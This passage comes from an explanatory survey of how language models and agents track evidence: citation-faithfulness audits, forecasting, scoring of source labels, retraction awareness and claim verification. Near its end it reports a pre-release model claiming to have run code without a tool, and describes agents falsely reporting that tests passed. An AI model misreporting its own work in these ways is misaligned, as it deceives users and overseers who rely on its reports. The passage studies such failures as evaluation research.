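where $\hat{p}$ is how often the model answers the main question correctly and $\hat{p}_i$ how often it answers the $i$th related question correctly. A model that is always right on the main question, and right 90% and 40% of the time on two related ones, scores 0.6. Among questions that a model had always answered correctly, they compared the top and bottom 35% by this score. Under pressure from other agents, accuracy fell by 11–19% in the top group and 23–29% in the bottom one. Related knowledge therefore says something about robustness that agreement across samples misses, although even the well-connected facts were far from secure.

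Giving way can be reasonable, because a model should lose some confidence when several agents independently report a different answer, and in these tests it had no way to check. The cases with true but irrelevant facts are clearer failures, since nothing in the context contradicted the right answer.

The researchers also trained a Qwen2.5 model on 100 facts it had not known, teaching it to give the same answer whatever related or random text came first. Its accuracy under pressure was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary methods. They acknowledge that such training could also protect false beliefs against correction. Training for constant answers teaches a model to keep its belief when someone mentions Leibniz, but a model that tracked evidential status would also revise that belief when told that a sensor was faulty.

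### Forecasts as a training signal

Forecasting comes closer than a quiz to testing a model's beliefs against the world. The answers to quiz questions are already written down, often in the training text. When a model forecasts an election or a price, nobody knows the outcome yet, and the forecast can turn out wrong.

Waiting for events is slow, so training would mostly use questions whose outcomes are already known. The developer picks events that happened after the model's training text ends, restricts any searches to documents from before the event, asks the model for a probability and scores it against the outcome. If a search returns a later document, the model can read the answer, and its good score will reflect retrieval instead of judgement. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* mentions event forecasting as a use of stated confidence, citing 2025 work by Turtel and colleagues.

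A single outcome also carries little information. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.9 scores better than the correct forecast of 0.7 whenever the event happens, which is most of the time. The correct forecast is better by only 0.04 on average, and this difference reaches two standard errors only after about 84 independent questions of this kind. Training on forecasts therefore needs many questions, and questions about the same election or market are not independent.

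The best AI forecasters now do about as well as professionals. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). They had led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own benchmark in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

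These results are for complete systems, including their search tools and the software that combines several forecasts, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from training on outcomes.

A good forecasting score also doesn't show what a forecast is based on. A bot that copies the price from a prediction market will score about as well as the market, but its forecast only reports other people's judgement. Another bot may have inferred the same number from polls. If someone manipulates the market, only the first bot's forecast loses its basis.

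### Scoring status labels

A scoring rule can reward the missing information directly if the model states probabilities for several labels. Let $p_k$ be the probability it gives to label $k$, and let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The Brier score becomes

$$\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2.$$

As an illustration, suppose a system states that a solder melts at 183 °C and gives probabilities of 0.7 that it observed this, 0.2 that someone reported it, 0.1 that it inferred it and 0 that it generated the figure itself without a basis. If it did observe the melting point, the cost is

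$$0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0^2 = 0.14.$$

If it inferred the figure, the cost is

$$0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.9^2 + 0^2 = 1.34.$$

With two labels, this version gives twice the single-probability score because it counts the same error once for each label. It is still proper, so a model does best by stating its true probability for each label.

These four labels mostly describe where a claim came from, so a second set would have to describe the state of the evidence for it. Developers could score both sets the same way, along with the probability that the claim is true.

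If 70% of a system's claims are observed, 20% reported and 10% inferred, a model that assigns those same probabilities to every claim is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.46. Only a lower score would show that it can distinguish the three types of claim. A developer who saw only the calibration error could miss a model's failure to do this.

Training also needs correct labels, which might come from execution logs. If these labels are available, reinforcement learning may be unnecessary. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that when the true label is known, training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum with less random variation. Reinforcement learning is still useful if the developer also wants to change which claims the model makes.

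A reward for labels alone would have the same flaw as a reward for calibration alone. A model could invent every figure and label each one "self-generated" with a probability of 1 without being penalized. The reward would also need a term for correct and useful claims, like the first term in Damani and colleagues' formula.

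## Audits of answers that cite retrieved sources

Citations are the source labels that users of language models see most often. A search product or research assistant links a sentence to a page, which the reader can open to check the claim. Researchers audit these citations by making the same check on thousands of answers, and some also edit the pages to test whether the model used them.

### How a system produces a citation

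Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual name for answering from retrieved passages. The system that Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, tested is typical:

1. The researchers split Wikipedia pages into passages of 100 tokens and put the page's title before each.
2. For each question, a keyword formula called BM25 picked 30 passages. It favours passages that share words with the question, especially rare words.
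3. A second program ranked the 30 passages more carefully and kept the best five.
4. Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained for this task, predicted which of the five were relevant and which to cite. It then wrote an answer without citations, followed by a version with them.

Other systems write the answer first, then search for supporting pages. Their citations cannot show where the answer came from, because the model did not have the pages when it answered.

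A citation can fail in four ways, and each needs a different check.

| Failure | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The link leads to a handbook page that nobody published | Open the link |
| The source does not support the claim | The page discusses solder but gives no melting point | Compare the claim with the page |
| The model did not use the source | The model recalled 183 °C, then found a page that agreed | Edit the page and run the model again |
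| The source has no basis | The page's author guessed 183 °C | Find out how the author knew |

### Measuring support

Most audits use the second check. Rashkin and colleagues standardized it in 2023 as "attribution to identified sources". A statement $s$ is attributable to a source $P$ if a reader would agree with the sentence "According to $P$, $s$".

Gao and colleagues automated a similar check the same year, using a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. Citation recall is the share of sentences supported by their cited passages taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations for which the sentence is supported and the cited passage either supports it alone or is needed alongside the others.

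For example, suppose a system gives a three-sentence answer with five citations:

| Sentence | Cited passages | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder with 63% tin and 37% lead melts at 183 °C. | 1 gives the figure; 2 is a history of soldering | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Pure tin melts at 232 °C and pure lead at 327 °C. | 3 gives the figure for tin; 4 gives the one for lead | Yes | 2 of 2 |
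| Most manufacturers stopped using it in 2006. | 5 is a list of manufacturers | No | 0 of 1 |

Citation recall is 2/3 (67%), and citation precision is 3/5 (60%). Passages 3 and 4 both count toward precision because removing either leaves the second sentence unsupported. If human readers agree with the classifier, two of the three sentences are attributable by Rashkin and colleagues' standard.

Trivial citations can distort such averages. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer cited several documents for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months", the information the user wanted.

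### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally affected the statement. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that confirms it. The citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the model took the answer from the document. They use "post-rationalization" for the unfaithful case, in which the model recalls the answer and then looks for a document that agrees. The answer and citation are identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the text which one occurred.

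In their test, they took a short phrase, typically two to four tokens, from an answer by Command R+ and added it to another document that gave the phrase no relevant context. They then ran the model again. Among answers in which the phrase reappeared, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document, 57% if the model had originally classified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had originally cited it for something else.

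These rates have no baseline, so they may include citations the model would have made without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) measured a baseline in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* by running the same passages without the planted words, then subtracted the result. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, which had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When the researchers added four words of that answer to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

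The model moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions about web pages. It never did so in the control, which omitted the planted words. The control mattered most for passages that the researchers had selected because the model already cited them for another sentence. Counting any citation of these passages gave rates of 79–90% with the planted words, but the control rate was 100%.

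Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web questions. The study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 7 points, so a small benefit remains possible. The result is unsurprising because the rewards did not depend on which passage an agent cited.

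The planting test shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may have read Ledger's name in the Ledger article both times and then chosen its citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, since the planted words were in the cartoon passage and the model had been instructed to answer from the passages.

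### Replacing a fact in the passages

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether models answer from memory. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that repeats the original number has relied on memory rather than the passages. Qwen2.5 7B followed the passages when they dated the first iPhone to 1967, but when they dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it still answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages.

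The share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to 13.3% in one with 14 billion, and was 15.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. In the four largest models, 89–100% of the answers from memory had citations, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

The rates depend heavily on the details of the test. The first version left the original number in the passages' titles, where the model could still read it. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The size of the change also mattered:

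| Change to the date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects an absurd date is behaving sensibly, so the smallest change gives the best estimate. Even then, the test measures what a model does when the passages contradict its memory. A model could copy 1037 from an accurate passage but rely on memory when the passage gives 1866. The test would then count its original citation as a failure, even though that citation was faithful.

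In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model's answer gave the altered number but also included the one learned in training and a warning that the source might be wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. They are more useful to a reader than answers that give only one number, because they show that the passage conflicts with what the model learned.

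Abbas and colleagues' rates are lower than Wallat and colleagues' 57% partly because Abbas and colleagues counted answers that a model gives despite the passages, while Wallat and colleagues counted citations that follow planted words. Neither study estimates how often ordinary users of current products receive unfaithful citations.

### Detecting answers from memory

Abbas and colleagues then asked whether software could detect these failures without running the model again. Classifiers that check whether a passage supports a claim did little better than chance, and the main one had AUCs of 0.45 to 0.55 across the six models. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers.

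That explanation works for ordinary passages but not for this experiment, because the edits had removed the original number from every passage. For Qwen2.5 7B, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the answer's number, while 96.5% of the cited answers from the passages did. Searching the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the result mainly shows that the classifiers were bad at noticing a changed number.

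Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages gave a better signal, with an average AUC of 0.79. But this signal mostly detected whether the model already knew the answer, and a model that knows an answer may still take its answer from the passages. When Qwen2.5 7B could give the number without any passages, it still followed the edited passages 87% of the time, and the AUC for these known answers was only 0.65. The researchers did not test detectors that read activations, such as Brink and colleagues' probe.

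Whether such a detector is worth using depends on the cost of errors. Suppose missing an answer from memory is $c$ times as bad as wrongly flagging a sound citation. If a share $p$ of flags are right, flagging helps when

$$cp > 1-p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

If a false flag and a miss are equally bad, flagging is worthwhile only when more than half of the flags are right. The best share in the study was 45%. If a miss is five times as bad as a false flag, the share needed falls to about 17%, so flagging can be worthwhile.

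### Research agents and medical answers

Audits of products mostly measure whether the cited sources support the answer, because outsiders usually cannot edit what a commercial system retrieves. *DeepTRACE* (2025) covers search engines and "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. The products included versions of GPT, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. Software split each answer into statements, and a language model judged whether the listed sources supported them. The researchers checked the model's judgments against those of human raters. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the research agents.

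*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two other benchmarks, which give different figures. On 100 doctoral-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search. On 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The questions, judges and definitions differ, so comparing these figures cannot establish whether agents improved between the audits. The paper notes that such benchmarks do not check whether the cited web addresses exist, which it tests separately.

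A system made of several agents can also lose a correct citation while it assembles a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) diagnoses such mistakes on 20 research tasks, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. In one case, an agent's notes cited Berkshire's 1992 shareholder letter, but the coordinating agent dropped the citation when it paraphrased them. In another, the notes and the final report cited different World Bank documents for the same information. An auditor who saw only the final report could not tell whether the error arose during research or writing.

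In a 2025 audit of medical answers called SourceCheckup, Wu, Wu and colleagues put 800 questions to seven models and used a language model to judge whether the source supported the statement in about 58,000 pairs. Between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one unsupported statement. Doctors' separate assessments agreed with these results. The second GPT-4o figure is higher because a single unsupported statement keeps a response from being fully supported. If responses had five statements, each with an independent 90% chance of being supported, only 59% of responses would be fully supported.

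### News answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports an audit that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The broadcasters' journalists then judged 2,709 of the answers.

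The auditors found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems, at 20%.

| Assistant | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| Copilot | 15% |
| Perplexity | 15% |

"Sourcing problem" covers several failures, including missing sources, invented links and real pages that do not contain the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched without supporting it. Perplexity gave nine links in its answer to a question about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but used three of them. The others included an article about a mumps outbreak in 2012.

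Gemini made false or unverifiable statements about sources in 54% of its answers, probably in part because the prompts asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. For example, Gemini attributed claims about the Los Angeles fires to CBC News but linked to five other websites. A user who did not name a broadcaster might see such errors less often. The judges worked for the broadcasters named in the prompts, so they knew the material well but had a stake in how the assistants treated it.

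This was the second round of the research, after a first that the BBC ran alone on answers from December 2024. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the drop does not measure improvement in the models alone. Gemini's sourcing hardly changed, while Copilot's rate of significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%.

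The EBU said in its 2025 press release that it planned to look for ways to continue the audit on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gave the October 2025 figures, and there is no sign of a third round. The default model in the audit was GPT-4o for ChatGPT and 2.5 Flash for Gemini, so the error rates describe much older systems than the assistants of late 2026.

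### Tracing an answer to training text

When a model answers from its weights, there is no retrieved page to check. Some models can learn to name training documents that carry identifiers, and researchers can search the training text themselves if the developer has released it.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, compares answers from the institute's OLMo models with their training text. It finds long, unusual stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training text and shows the documents that contain them. A match proves that the words were in the training text, but not that the model learned the claim from that document. The method also misses documents that state the same fact in other words.

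Influence estimates try to measure cause instead. They ask how much more likely an answer would become if a document had counted slightly more in training. Let $\nabla L(q)$ be the gradient of the loss on an answer $q$, and $\nabla L(d)$ the gradient of the loss on a document $d$. Then

$$\text{influence}(d,q) \approx \nabla L(q)^T H^{-1} \nabla L(d),$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. A positive value means that more training on the document would make the answer more likely.

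The most influential document may not state the fact. Suppose a model has two weights, $H$ leaves the gradients unchanged, and the gradient for the answer "183 °C" is (2, 1). A handbook page gives this figure, but the model has trained on so many copies that it already predicts the page well, so the page's gradient is small, (0.1, 0.1), and its influence is 0.3. A less familiar table of other alloys' melting points has a gradient of (1, 0) and an influence of 2. The table doesn't mention this solder, but it teaches the model to answer such questions with a temperature in degrees.

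In 2024, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues traced facts in an 8-billion-parameter model through more than 160 billion tokens of training text. Their influence method was best at finding passages that affected the model's predictions, but BM25, which doesn't use the model, was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some influential passages only strengthened the model's expectations about common names or types of relation. Influence and factual support agreed more closely as models grew and trained on more text.

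In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for agents, noting that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. A complete account of an answer would therefore need to record both what influenced it and what supports it.

### What a perfect citation leaves out

Suppose a system states that a solder melts at 183 °C and cites a handbook page. The page gives that figure, and if someone edits it to read 190 °C, the system's answer changes to match. The citation has perfect precision and recall, and it passes the faithfulness test. These results would be the same whether the handbook's author melted a sample, copied the figure from another handbook or guessed it.

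Gao and colleagues' measures compare a claim with the page cited for it, and Wallat and colleagues' definition also covers whether the model used the page. Wang and colleagues note that work on attribution usually takes each source as given. To learn whether anyone tested the claim, an auditor has to find out how the page's author knew it, which may mean following several more links.

In one failure from the news audit, Gemini cited a Wikipedia page for a claim about Elon Musk's appeal to extremist groups. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. The journalists could not establish where the claim came from.

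In another answer, Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. A support checker could reasonably approve the citation because the words appear on the page, even though they express a politician's opinion.

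## Checking the evidence behind scientific and news claims

A system that grades the evidence behind a published claim has to look beyond the page where the claim appears. It could search for other evidence, note what source the author appeals to, or check whether a journal has retracted the paper.

### Verifying claims against the literature

Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, tested whether AI agents can work out if the scientific literature as a whole supports or refutes a claim. Their dataset, ProClaim-eval, contains 718 one-sentence claims from five expert-curated databases. They labelled each claim "support" or "refute" based on the curators' records.

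| Database | Subject | Claims | Basis for "support" | Basis for "refute" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectomeDB | Signals between cells | 305 | New in 2025, with at least two publications | Curators rejected an entry from 2020 |
| SIGNOR | Effects of one protein on another | 101 | Experts confirmed the effect | Curators removed the entry, or the claim reverses a confirmed effect |
| ExTRI | Gene regulation | 125 | At least five papers agree | Every curated sentence denies it |
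| NASA Exoplanet Archive | Planets | 102 | Confirmed since 2024, with at least two publications | Astronomers later ruled the planet out |
| NUBASE | Excited states of atomic nuclei | 85 | Measured state, discovered since 2015 | Physicists later disproved the state |

One abstract per claim was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge claims from ConnectomeDB and SIGNOR reliably. Given an expert's reference abstract for each claim, the model matched the label 60.3% of the time, while answering "support" every time would have matched 55%. Given five abstracts from a search instead, it matched 52.2%.

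The researchers' own agent, ProClaim, searches in up to four rounds. A smaller model extracts relevant facts from each paper, and the agent stores each fact in a file with its source and whether it supports the claim. A small classifier decides when to stop searching. The table compares ProClaim with two general-purpose agents, Claude Code and Codex, by the percentage of labels each matched. All three used Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off.

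| Database | ProClaim | Claude Code | Codex | Always giving the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectomeDB | 78 | 74 | 74 | 60 |
| SIGNOR | 80 | 83 | 86 | 62 |
| ExTRI | 72 | 82 | 79 | 61 |
| NASA | 66 | 55 | 57 | 54 |
| NUBASE | 52 | 22 | 19 | 91 |

Overall, ProClaim matched 73% of labels and the other two matched 68%. The difference is statistically significant, but ProClaim used several times more compute. The NUBASE scores look worse than they are because abstaining counts as a mismatch. ProClaim abstained on 36% of the NUBASE claims and Claude Code on 65%, so each gave a wrong verdict on only about one claim in eight.

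In a further test on 200 claims, the researchers gave Sonnet the same papers in different forms. It matched 77% of the labels when given the stored facts, 70% with the full texts and 65% with the abstracts. Keeping a record of the facts in each paper therefore seems to help. But the record does not include how each fact was established, so a measurement and a passing remark can look the same.

### "Contradicted" and "no adequate evidence"

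Ai and colleagues told every system to answer "refute" if papers contradict a claim or if a thorough search finds nothing to support it, and "uncertain" if the relevant evidence is incomplete or conflicting. They argue that a claim carries the burden of proof. This makes sense for a curator deciding whether to add an entry to a database, but readers can't tell from a "refute" verdict whether papers contradicted the claim or the search found no support.

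"Refute" covers both claims that a test has contradicted and claims that nobody has tested. Suppose someone claims that a new alloy melts at 183 °C. If a laboratory has measured 200 °C, a test contradicts the claim. If nobody has published a measurement, the claim is untested, and the sensible response is to melt a sample.

The significance of an empty search depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let $s$ be the probability that it finds support for a true claim, and assume that it never finds support for a false one. An empty search then changes the odds to

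$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{nothing found})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{nothing found})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\,(1-s).$$

For a claim that starts at 50%, an empty search lowers the probability to 9% if $s$ is 0.9, but only to 44% if $s$ is 0.2.

Searches can fail for trivial reasons. When the researchers entered the full text of the 85 NUBASE claims into the search engine Semantic Scholar, 83 returned no papers, although 77 of the 85 are true, so the researchers had to write shorter queries for their simplest baseline. An agent that treated these empty results as the outcome of a thorough search would have marked almost every claim as refuted.

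Merging the labels also makes the scores less informative. An agent that finds the paper disproving a planet's existence gets the same credit as one that finds nothing and answers "refute". The curators' records often have enough detail for a finer label. A nuclear state that was disproved has been contradicted by evidence, whereas a ConnectomeDB entry that curators rejected because its paper was retracted has only lost its support.

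*CONFIRM* (2026) checks claims that AI agents make about brain scans. It excludes 221 claims from its scores because the literature has no direct evidence on them. This avoids treating missing evidence as refutation, but most of the claims go unscored. A separate "no adequate evidence" label, with a record of the searches behind it, would keep them in the test.

Labels from databases can also be out of date. All 121 "refute" claims from ConnectomeDB were entries in its 2020 release, so a benchmark built from that release would have counted them as true. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may have the same weakness. If a new experiment overturned a NUBASE entry from 2020, an agent that found the experiment and answered correctly would be marked wrong.

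### What agreement adds to an experiment

Repeating an experiment with the same badly calibrated sensor does not reveal the error. A laboratory with a separately calibrated sensor would expose it, and a different method could expose an error that both sensors share. Agreement among experts helps guard against such errors when the experts draw on separate tests. Experts can also check the tests themselves, as curators did for the SIGNOR claims when they assessed the experimental methods and looked for confusion between similarly named proteins, such as CDK2 and CK2.

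When papers trace back to the same data, their agreement is only repetition, and more papers add little or no evidence, as with copied reports. Ai and colleagues call the five papers behind each supported ExTRI claim independent, but do not describe checking whether they report separate experiments. The refuted ExTRI claims almost always rest on a single paper, so their "consensus" may be one negative result.

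The classifier that stops ProClaim's search cannot detect repetition either. Its ten inputs include the number of papers, their citations and the prestige of their journals, but none indicates whether the papers share data. In its training data, three papers for a claim and two against it counted as sufficient evidence. The researchers note that "sufficient" here means a clean set of papers, not strong evidence.

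### What news sentences appeal to

News articles often indicate how a claim reached the reporter. *FACTAPPEAL* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2026) presents 3,226 labelled sentences from English-language news published between 2020 and 2022. Two annotators marked each factual claim, whether it appeals to a source, and if so, what kind.

| Connection to the event | Source is a person | Source is not a person |
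|---|---|---|
| Direct | Active participant, witness or official | Direct evidence, such as a photograph |
| Through general expertise | Expert | Expert document or news report |

The annotations also record whether the source is named, whether the sentence quotes or paraphrases it, and any credentials the sentence gives for it. A quotation counts as an appeal only if it uses the source's authority to establish a fact. When a reporter quotes Elon Musk's prediction that Starship will land on Mars, the sentence only reports what Musk said. Claims without an appeal were nearly twice as common as claims with one.

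The researchers trained seven models to find and label these parts of a sentence. The smaller models classified each token, while the larger ones rewrote the sentence with tags. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, did best with a macro-F1 of 0.73, and the far smaller RoBERTa reached 0.70. Gemma was good at recognising claims with an appeal (0.85) and without one (0.89), but worse at identifying the type of source, scoring 0.71 for direct evidence, 0.62 for experts and 0.57 for witnesses. Some types are rare and each model was trained only once, so small differences mean little. The researchers did not test frontier models.

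Developers could use FactAppeal to train models to report the source of a claim. They could train a model to tag the sources in retrieved sentences, then reward answers that keep the tags, so that "a witness said the driver ran a red light" does not become "the driver ran a red light". Adding copies of each sentence with only the source changed would help prevent the model from guessing the tag from the topic.

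When a sentence contains several sources, the labels do not show which claim comes from which source. They also record the authority a writer invokes, even if that authority is only purported. "Expert document" covers both a report of an experiment and an institution's summary of other people's work, so developers would need another label to show whether anyone tested the claim.

### Whether models notice retractions

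When a journal retracts a paper, the paper's claims may lose their support even though their wording stays the same. The effect depends on the reason for the retraction. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) found that retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of a large set of papers, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. A plagiarised result may still be true, and readers may have counted a duplicated study twice.

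Training text often includes retracted papers without mentioning that they were retracted. Gracia searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used for training, and estimated that it contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of the retracted papers in a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. In a separate sample of 397 retracted papers, 53% were cited in works published at least a year after the retraction. An AI model did the reading for the study, with little human review.

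Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. The models had no web access. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. They rarely called a valid paper retracted, but when they did, they often invented a detailed retraction notice.

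These figures may understate what the models knew, because their instructions were to answer "from its title and abstract". In many replies, the models said that the supplied text did not mention a retraction, which is a reasonable answer to that instruction. The models also tended to miss the same papers. All three missed 125 of the 161, when about 98 would be expected if their answers were independent, so agreement among them would be weak evidence that a paper has not been retracted.

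Models may also judge a paper by its author's reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list included 50 retracted and 50 valid papers by Joachim Boldt, who has a record number of retractions, as well as papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's valid papers as retracted, but only about 4.5% of the papers by the other J. Boldts, as you would expect if they relied partly on his reputation.

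AI tools with access to search still mishandled retracted papers in 2025. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They ranged from a request for an overview of the topic to a question about why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for eight papers. Three tools made for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) answered all five correctly for none. Getting all five right is a strict standard, but SciSpace also included retracted papers in topic overviews, without a warning, in 8 of 15 cases. The tools have probably changed since then.

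*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that benchmarks could use to penalise such citations:

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without warning}}{\max(1,\ \text{all citations used as support})}.$$

A report with 20 supporting citations scores 0.9 if two of them are to retracted papers and carry no warning. A report with no citations scores a perfect 1, so the measure needs to be paired with a test of whether claims have any support.

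Models can use a correction when they are told about it. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages, nearly all from European Union law, and asked which version applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time. When each version had its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time. The test was easy because the labels nearly stated the answer, and it does not show what effect such labels would have in training data. But it suggests that the main obstacle for larger models was missing information about each version's status, which publishers already provide in machine-readable form.

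### Analysis, literature and synthesis

An AI-written research report can combine results of its own data analysis, findings from papers and conclusions drawn from both. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had experts check these three kinds of statement separately. The paper's system, also called Kosmos, analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it. The experts assessed 102 statements from three reports without seeing the citations, trying to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature.

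| Type of statement | Accurate | Approximate count | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74–92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36–77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71–86% |

The counts are those that fit the published percentages, and the ranges are calculated from them. Synthesis statements are probably less accurate than the other types, but with only about 19 statements, the size of the gap is uncertain. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically important ones, and independent evaluators noted that it made overly strong claims. A link to the code or paper therefore lets a reader trace a conclusion to its source, but it doesn't show that the source supports the conclusion.

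Even an accurate data-analysis statement is tested only in a limited sense, because an expert who reanalyses the same dataset can catch a coding error but not a faulty sensor that corrupted the data. The experts could initially answer "unsure", but the researchers clarified unclear statements and then asked for a definite verdict, so the results have no category for inadequate evidence.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026) scores AI-written research by splitting an agent's conclusions into separate claims and comparing them with the findings of a published paper. Any claim without a match counts as false, so a correct discovery that isn't in the paper would lower the score.

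*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests agents in simulated laboratories where its designers know the truth. Of 126 reports, 43 were correct and 69 were plausible but wrong. These figures are not an error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose more failed runs than successful ones. They also counted a report as wrong if it left open a main question that the hidden truth settles, so an agent that honestly reports that it has too little evidence gets the same label as one that reports a false cause.

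A rubric in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) requires reports to separate interpretation from description. The system may interpret only inside blocks marked as AI interpretation, and every claim elsewhere must cite a figure, a table or the dataset's statistics. In a report like those from Kosmos, such blocks would show readers which statements most need checking.

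## Comparing agents' reports with their execution logs

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that output from a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model included claims to have run code, although the model had no tool for doing so. The missing tool was enough to show that these claims were false, so nobody had to judge the model's intentions to score them.

When agents do have tools, researchers can make the same kind of check on ordinary work. If an agent reports "I ran the tests and they passed," a complete execution log shows whether it ran a test command and whether that command reported a pass. This is a clearer test than most of the ones used to distinguish recalled from retrieved answers, where researchers often could not tell which source a model had used.

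A log can show that a report is false without showing that the model knew it. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "honesty bug" for an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgment at the time. Suppose a log records a failed test and the agent reports that all tests passed. If the agent's written reasoning just before the report states that one test failed, that is evidence of an honesty bug. Without such evidence, the agent may have misread the result or lost it when software shortened its context. Someone who only wants to know whether a claim has been tested can ignore the distinction, because the report is wrong in either case.

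### Tools that return nothing usable

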